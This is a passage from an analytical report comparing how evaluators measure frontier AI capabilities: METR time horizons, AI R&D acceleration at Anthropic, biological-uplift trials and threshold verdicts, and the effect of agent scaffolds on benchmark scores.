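METR's January analysis put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at 89 days for models released since 2024. UK AISI refitted METR's data in its May 2026 post on the pace of cyber capability and got a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. At those rates, the 50% horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year and the 80% horizon about 7-fold.

The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because one is for 50% reliability and the other for 80%. If new models' success rates fall more gradually with task length than old ones' did, as Opus 4.5's do, the 80% horizon will grow more slowly than the 50% horizon. The date each trend starts from may matter just as much. UK AISI's doubling time of 4.2 months is about 128 days, almost the same as METR's 131 days for the 50% horizon since 2023.

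ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even when the horizons changed a lot. This is because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. For example, if METR recruited its strongest people for the hardest tasks, those tasks look shorter than they are and the estimated horizons of the newest models are too low. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data.

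METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper updates the time-horizon chart using a new suite that includes much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

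Estimates of the doubling time for recent models run from about three months to a little over four. These agree fairly well, but they all rely on tasks that METR chose and people that METR timed. Reanalyzing the results can reveal mistakes in the curve fitting but not in the underlying data. To reproduce the measurement, another group would have to build its own task suite and time its own people.

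### Benchmark tasks and real ones

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports the share of tasks given to agents by OpenAI's own researchers that the agents completed on their own. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. The last two come from drawing a METR-style curve through those figures, with each range of task lengths placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
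|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

In this calculation, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, which is a doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The same results can therefore support opposite conclusions. The calculation is crude because it draws a curve through only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the data.

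*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, uses the same source to make the pessimistic case. Naam raises OpenAI's success rates to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools, and gets an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. For Google, which published similar data, he gets nine minutes. He calculates that horizons predicted from general capability scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times longer than Google's.

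Those large ratios partly reflect a difference in units. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam reports that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR records as a working week could take the researcher who would actually do it half a day. His comparison also uses horizons extrapolated from a capability index instead of METR's measurements. Dividing METR's horizon of a working week for Astra by the roughly two hours implied by OpenAI's data gives a ratio of about 18 at 50% reliability. The difference between specialists and generalists could account for more than half of that ratio on a logarithmic scale. The rest presumably arises because real work has vague goals and no automatic grading.

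OpenAI's average also depends on the mix of tasks. Its agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run but on only 25% of requests to write code for running models efficiently. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed what they ask for as the agents improved. The trend understates progress if researchers now hand over harder work, and overstates it if they have learned what the agents are good at. METR's fixed suite avoids this problem, but it can't show whether the skills carry over to a real laboratory.

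### Interns, authors and employees

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. It is compatible with a 35% success rate on 4-to-8-hour tasks, because that rate counts only tasks that agents finished alone, while people can direct an intern and help it when it gets stuck.

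Kirgis and colleagues set a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. The original authors knew their questions better than any other judge could, but they may have favoured results that resembled their own, and two papers are a very small sample.

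METR's November update supports the same conclusion. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later tried six newer models on its own staff's work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of them met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capability index.

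This is the most convincing agreement between evaluators on AI research, because the three groups used different tasks and different judges. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim about interns, since under OpenAI's definition people still choose the question, decide which result matters and write it up well. OpenAI also says that humans remain central to its AI development.

### Verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol

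OpenAI's framework has High and Critical thresholds for AI self-improvement, as it does for hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that Sol is below High. METR concluded that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the higher Critical threshold. METR's conclusion is weaker and doesn't confirm OpenAI's, because METR did not say whether Sol had reached High.

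METR also couldn't base its verdict on its own horizon measurement, which it had just called unreliable. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities, so METR and OpenAI agreed partly because they were looking at the same evidence. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says they didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

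OpenAI has since reached a different verdict on a newer model, rating GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released outside the company, thezvi writes. Epoch found that the same model falls short of an employee, but this neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's rating, because Epoch tested the model on its own institute's work and not against OpenAI's threshold.

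### Has AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but left open whether the conclusion was true. METR's reviewers thought that a staff survey on AI use had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that much of the remaining evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring, was not public.

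Between August and October METR investigated the question inside the company, which gave it information about training, computing power and unreleased models' results, as well as interviews with staff. The estimates had risen by then:

| Estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
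| METR, from Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's figures and explains that 1.9 exceeds 1.7 because METR included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. Both parties used Anthropic's own index, so this is close to a like-for-like comparison, and the results agree well within the margin of error. Sharing an index also means that the comparison checks Anthropic's arithmetic more than the index itself. METR noted that the index consists of easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

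A verdict that depends on a doubling can't be secure when the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, based on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report. But her colleagues' overall range includes values as low as 1.3.

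The cause of the speed-up is more disputed than its size. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that the use of AI accounts for roughly 80% of it, and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's public record shows the company catching up with its rivals. METR also acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

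OpenAI's data offer a partial test of the catching-up explanation. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's capability index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's estimate for the frontier since late 2024 is 14 points a year, according to iXBT. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, but the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index. If AI were doubling the speed of research everywhere, OpenAI's figure would probably be higher still, although Anthropic may have got more out of its agents than OpenAI has.

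Surveys do little to settle this. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence. Working faster on one's own tasks also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor, because experiments still wait for computers.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a controlled experiment instead of guesses. People were randomly assigned to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The group with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8. The similarity to the 1.9 for Anthropic is a coincidence. The experiment compared two models on a single task, and both groups had AI help, so it can't show how much faster either group was than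 people without AI.

Outsiders can't yet judge METR's explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Another evaluator with the same access might well have reached a different estimate of AI's share of the acceleration.

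## Do they agree about biological and chemical capability?

Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability by having it attack a practice network, but they have no equally direct test of whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. In biology and chemistry, they rely on indirect evidence from question sets, agent tasks with biology software, and uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who don't on the same tasks.

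### What each kind of evidence can show

Question sets are the cheapest kind of evaluation to run. One of them, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), consists of questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Scores on VCT or on LAB-Bench, which US AISI used in 2024, are easy to compare between models, but they measure what a model knows, not what a person could do with its help.

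Small changes in format also change the scores. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on an early version of VCT that asked for one right answer. When SecureBio made the models identify every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone who read only OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better than o1 on this test.

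In an agent task, the model uses software to do biology work, such as planning a long laboratory process or predicting a molecule's behavior from its genetic sequence. A good score shows that the model can do this work by itself, but the grader can't tell whether the result would work in a laboratory. Anthropic plans to retire one DNA-design test for roughly this reason. It explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with stricter and looser safeguards) that the grader may pass designs that wouldn't function and reject some that would.

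Most biological thresholds concern how much a model helps someone, and uplift studies come closest to measuring that. One group gets a model and the internet, the other gets only the internet, and the difference in their results is the uplift. These studies are slow and expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic in July 2025 and none for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

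Developers rely on these kinds of evidence to different degrees. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, question sets made up about 40% of the biological tests in Anthropic's model reports, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 also covers an uplift trial and red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they receive. CAISI took part in some of that work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses only automated tests as evidence on chemical and biological risk. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier.

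SecureBio, an outside tester, writes many of the tests that developers run. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes the organization's shift from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it expands harmful capabilities.

### The same generation of models, opposite headlines

Two studies from February 2026 gave novices models from mid-2025 and reached conclusions that seem to contradict each other.

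Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

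Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere gave 57 novices eight sets of on-screen biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Language models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

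Differences in model versions can't explain much of this contrast, because both studies offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The studies differed much more in what they measured, since Zhang and colleagues counted right answers and Hong and colleagues counted physical results. In the laboratory, the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

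The control group's resources matter too. On one of the on-screen sets, a long virology design task, novices with models scored no higher than those without (0.53 against 0.58). Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, so they had to read the information rather than search for it. If that is right, much of the uplift elsewhere came from models helping novices find information faster than they could with a search engine. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and the models refused some requests.

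The headline numbers also use different measures. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 4.16 times "more accurate" is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing). Going from 5% to a little over 17% multiplies the odds by about four but the accuracy by only about three and a half. The two measures differ more when success is common. In Hong and colleagues' cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, against 55% of those without. The ratio of success rates is 1.25, and the odds ratio is about 1.8.

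### How much a null result rules out

Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with models. Although the trial was large for its kind, so few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference on the main outcome is therefore weak evidence about whether models help.

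The researchers then combined all five tasks in a statistical analysis that they had not planned beforehand. It estimated that the AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a modest reduction) to 2.62 (more than double). The analysis put the chance of some benefit at about 85%. People with AI models also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The same trial could therefore be reported as showing that AI doesn't help novices make a virus, or that it helps them at almost every stage.

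Both outcomes may matter for risk, because an attacker with eight weeks and one chance needs to finish, while one with a year might eventually turn steady progress into success. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because their participants had only four hours of training in using models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outscored novices who used them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

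Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that developers rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning the hands-on skill that people supposedly can't learn from text. As a counterexample, they cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemical work to make explosives. The laboratory trial gives their argument mixed support. Growing cells was supposed to depend on tacit skill, yet over half of the internet-only group managed it, far more than the researchers expected. But nearly everyone failed the other core tasks.

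### Smaller trials, including the developers' own

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed a routine experiment with bacteria, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, a lead at least that large would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The paper is inconsistent about how many people in the control group succeeded by the second attempt (its description implies two, but its total is three).

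Anthropic's trials measure written work. The Future of Life Institute described one in which groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had Claude without its safeguards, and the other had basic internet resources. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues report notable uplift in such trials and say this contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

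In a later Anthropic trial, participants wrote virology protocols. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people using that model averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. The two models came out about two months apart, so an uplift estimate can go out of date quickly.

| Trial | People | Work | With a model | Without |
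|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks in a laboratory | 5.2% finished the core tasks | 6.6% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Three-day experiment | 3 of 5, first attempt | 1 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | On-screen problems | Over 17% accuracy | About 5% |
| Anthropic, weapon plans | Groups of 8–10 | Written plan, up to two days | Notable uplift | — |
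| Anthropic, virology protocols | — | Written protocol | Average score up to 0.68 | 0.27 |

The highest score in the last row is for "agentic Mythos Preview", which may mean the model worked without a human participant, so the ratio of 0.68 to 0.27 isn't necessarily uplift to people. The other figures show large gains when the outcome is a text and small or uncertain gains when it is a physical product. But this difference could be due to who ran the trials, because no developer's trial in the table involved laboratory work.

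### Verdicts when the developer can't rule a capability out

OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds similarly. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It meets Anthropic's current CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

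| Model | Verdict |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | Below High, but "on the cusp" |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stronger protections as a precaution |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Below Google DeepMind's threshold |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, as a precaution |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | CB-1 treated as reached, CB-2 not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | CB-1 treated as reached, CB-2 not reached |

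In spring 2025, all three developers published results on some version of VCT, but they used the results differently. Anthropic said its step was precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind apparently still wanted positive evidence that a model could give that help. By July, OpenAI had also taken the precautionary approach with ChatGPT agent, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. The verdicts converged partly because the developers had settled on the same burden of proof, which they could do without agreeing about what any model can do.

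Two developers who both treat a threshold as crossed agree on what to do, but one may think dangerous uplift is likely while the other thinks it merely possible. Both views are also hard to contradict with an outside result. Hong and colleagues' trial doesn't refute "we can't rule it out", since its interval includes an uplift of more than two and a half times. Only a much larger trial, using the current model and participants who were good at using it, could refute that claim.

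Precaution is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it leaves less evidence for others to compare. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the corresponding safeguards are already in place. It also treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 partly because the model is more capable than earlier models that Anthropic treated the same way, so this verdict rests partly on earlier judgments that were provisional.

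### The threshold that still depends on evidence

A model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which covers new weapons, if it can functionally substitute for the scarce human experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need. Anthropic decided that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 had crossed it. According to *Claude Fable 5*, an online copy of Anthropic's June 2026 card, the company found this judgment much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

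Much of the evidence comes from experts, who disagreed when they rated Mythos 5.1's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two of the three chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. The biology experts' median was 2. No expert has given any Anthropic model a 4, which supports the verdict, but with so few raters, one person could have changed that.

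A tabletop exercise points somewhat the other way. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise, though specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed technical problems that the model had missed. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how much of this was uplift. (Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.)

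*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the published outside opinion on the model, agrees with Anthropic, concluding that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2. The reviewers worked from Anthropic's published evidence, so they checked its reasoning but didn't independently measure the model's capabilities. They also criticize the small number of experts and argue that the model may have had too small a budget on an RNA design task. Their main complaint is that Anthropic gave outside groups a version of the model to test for other risks but disclosed no outside testing for chemical and biological risks.

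The wording of the threshold may affect an evaluator's conclusion as much as the evidence does. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute". Anthropic's June card stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. An evaluator who applied the older wording to the same results might well have concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

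### What developers' reports leave out

An outsider can judge whether a verdict follows from the evidence only if the developer describes that evidence properly. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting standard for this purpose after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, which cover:

- what threat a test is relevant to, and which results would rule a capability in or out
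- how the evaluator built and graded the test
- which model version the evaluator tested, with what safeguards and elicitation
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- how humans performed on the same test
- how the results led to the conclusion

STREAM assesses how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are, so a developer could satisfy every criterion with a poor test. Its main checklist applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, and an appendix gives preliminary guidance for uplift studies. If details are too sensitive to publish, the developer can show them to an independent party, which then vouches for them in the report.

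Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately and then settled their differences with a third, and the companies had a chance to object. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, fully or in part, but each individual test did much worse:

| Report | Best-documented test |
|---|---|
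| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 applicable criteria |
| Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the reports met any of the remaining seven criteria. For example, none included sample questions, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Google DeepMind also left out human scores. Reed and colleagues added them and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed experts on three of its six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of VCT. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, but they date from spring 2025, so they aren't evidence of how developers report now.

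Critics went further in 2025, saying that the published results often pointed to dangerous capability and that developers didn't explain why they had concluded otherwise. OpenAI rated o3 below its High capability threshold, although the model matched or beat experts on three of the company's four biology tests. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4 below its threshold without making clear which results led to that decision.

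One reply is that beating experts at answering questions doesn't mean a model can get a novice through months of laboratory work. A later trial by Hong and colleagues gave this some support. Reed and colleagues also accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a fixed formula, and that publishing some details could help attackers or competitors. But a developer that weighs the evidence this way can still state publicly, before testing, what kinds of results would raise its estimate of the risk.

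For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives a score it would consider notable on each automated test relevant to CB-1. The model passed that score on VCT and two long virology tasks but missed it on the DNA-design test. Anthropic combined these results with its other evidence and concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1. Another evaluator applying the same rule would still have to guess how many notable scores are enough.

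## How much do the scaffold and the prompt change the result?

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks, tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two scaffolds. Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, and the score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number that people took. It doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but the two scores are an unusually clear example of how much a scaffold can change a result, because the evaluator, the model and the games stayed the same.

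### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The two scaffolds differ in what Astra can retain. ARC Prize's "Standard harness" gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "Provider Adapter harness" uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It carries Astra's private reasoning (the working a model writes before it answers) over from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations (OpenAI calls this compaction) instead of cutting them off.

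The headline scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives the results at matching settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
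| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 a run compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness. The scaffold also affects what an evaluator would conclude about reasoning effort. More effort mostly raises the score a lot with the Standard harness but makes almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. One exception is that Astra did better on the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model that can't reason privately may put more of its thinking into its notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

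OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why Sol did so badly on the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages, including Sol's earlier moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

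Reports can easily compare scores from different scaffolds. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. On that harness, Astra's score is about 8 times Sol's, rather than 13 times.

### What a scaffold consists of

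Memory is only one part of a scaffold. Each of the parts below can help a model or get in its way:

| Part | How it can raise a score | How it can lower a score |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model can run code, search or inspect a program instead of guessing | A tool times out, or its environment differs from the grader's |
| Memory handling | The model builds on what it has already learned | The scaffold drops or garbles something the model needs later |
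| Error recovery | The model gets another chance after a malformed command | Repeated retries use up the budget |
| Planning | A written plan keeps a long task on course | The model follows a bad plan, or wastes effort on an easy task |
| Several agents | One copy of the model checks another's work | Each copy sees only part of the problem |
| Output parsing | The grader receives the answer in the right form | A correct answer counts as wrong |

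o1's tool-calling trouble and Singapore's faulty parser in the school maths test were faults of this kind. A newer example comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of 642 programming tasks. Two of its three scaffolds gave agents a different copy of Node, a program for running JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed.

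Early demonstrations that the scaffold matters mostly involved adding tools. Project Naptime, a 2024 scaffold from Google, made GPT-4 Turbo much better at exploiting buffer overflows by giving it a debugger and other tools that human security researchers use. Any current evaluator would provide tools like these, so recent experiments mostly compare reasonable scaffolds.

### Same model, same tasks, different scaffold

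Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran one of the more careful of these experiments and registered the hypotheses before collecting data. GAIA is a set of questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. Five models attempted 139 questions three times each with three scaffolds:

- ReAct, the simple loop that the US and UK institutes used in 2024.
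- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the model plays three roles: one breaks up the task, one does the work and one reviews it.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without using tools and then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

The largest gap between scaffolds was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. On the same questions, GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds were only six points apart.

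The 28-point gap probably overstates the effect of the loop itself. It excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's service, which mainly affected the two structured scaffolds. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap halves to 14 points, and it stays close to 14 points when Starace keeps only questions that every model and scaffold completed at least once. ReAct also had an interactive web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools and improved Opus's results by almost the same amount, so the tools may account for much of the difference.

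The structure of the loop can matter by itself, though. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% with planner-then-executor, clearly below its score with either of the other scaffolds. It scored 23 points higher with its best scaffold.

On software tasks, the scaffold's effect varies a lot. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standardized scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The paper also cites differences of up to 48 points for one model on a coding benchmark with only 50 tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports smaller differences for Opus 4.5 on software repairs. The model scored 76.8% with a minimal scaffold, 77.6% with a full framework and 80.9% in Anthropic's own report. Changing the model within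 one scaffold often added over 20 points, though those upgrades span several generations. The survey also finds that elaborate scaffolds aren't reliably better than simple ones with well-chosen tools.

Some of the published gaps between scaffolds may be mostly noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared four scaffolds on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40% to 67%. Each scaffold got one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so the gap is four tasks, and chance alone could account for about two. ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models in the experiment, which is harder to attribute to chance.

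A scaffold can also change how many tokens a model uses per solved task. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with a scaffold called Pi, and 2.6 million with a minimal scaffold that offered only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million with each of the three scaffolds. An evaluator with a tight token limit could therefore find Kimi K3 weaker with the minimal scaffold, even if the model would do equally well with both scaffolds without a limit.

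None of these studies used hacking tasks, so applying their results to cyber evaluations takes some inference. In the joint exercise of July 2025, removing a tool lowered hacking scores only slightly, but the two models were weak and had generous budgets. Memory handling is more likely to matter for the strongest models. In a long attack like The Last Ones, a model that loses track of the passwords it has stolen would have to repeat parts of the attack.

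### Does the ranking survive a change of scaffold?

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models. It uses about 30,000 attempts by 54 models with 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks, plus data from a further collection. Its measure, inter-scaffold reliability, is close to 1 when two scaffolds rank the models in the same order and close to 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. Reliability ranged from 0.151 to 0.852, depending on the benchmark.

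An earlier study by Ndzomga, which Starace cites, was more reassuring. Across 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, it found that model rankings were stable even though scores weren't. Hardy and colleagues' results partly agree, since rankings were also fairly stable at the top of their range. Most benchmarks in their main dataset had only two scaffolds, so the value for any one benchmark is uncertain.

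Hardy and colleagues also found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total score. Two evaluators could therefore report the same hacking score even if one saw the model break into a web server and the other saw it only crack codes.

### Scaffolds that other models build

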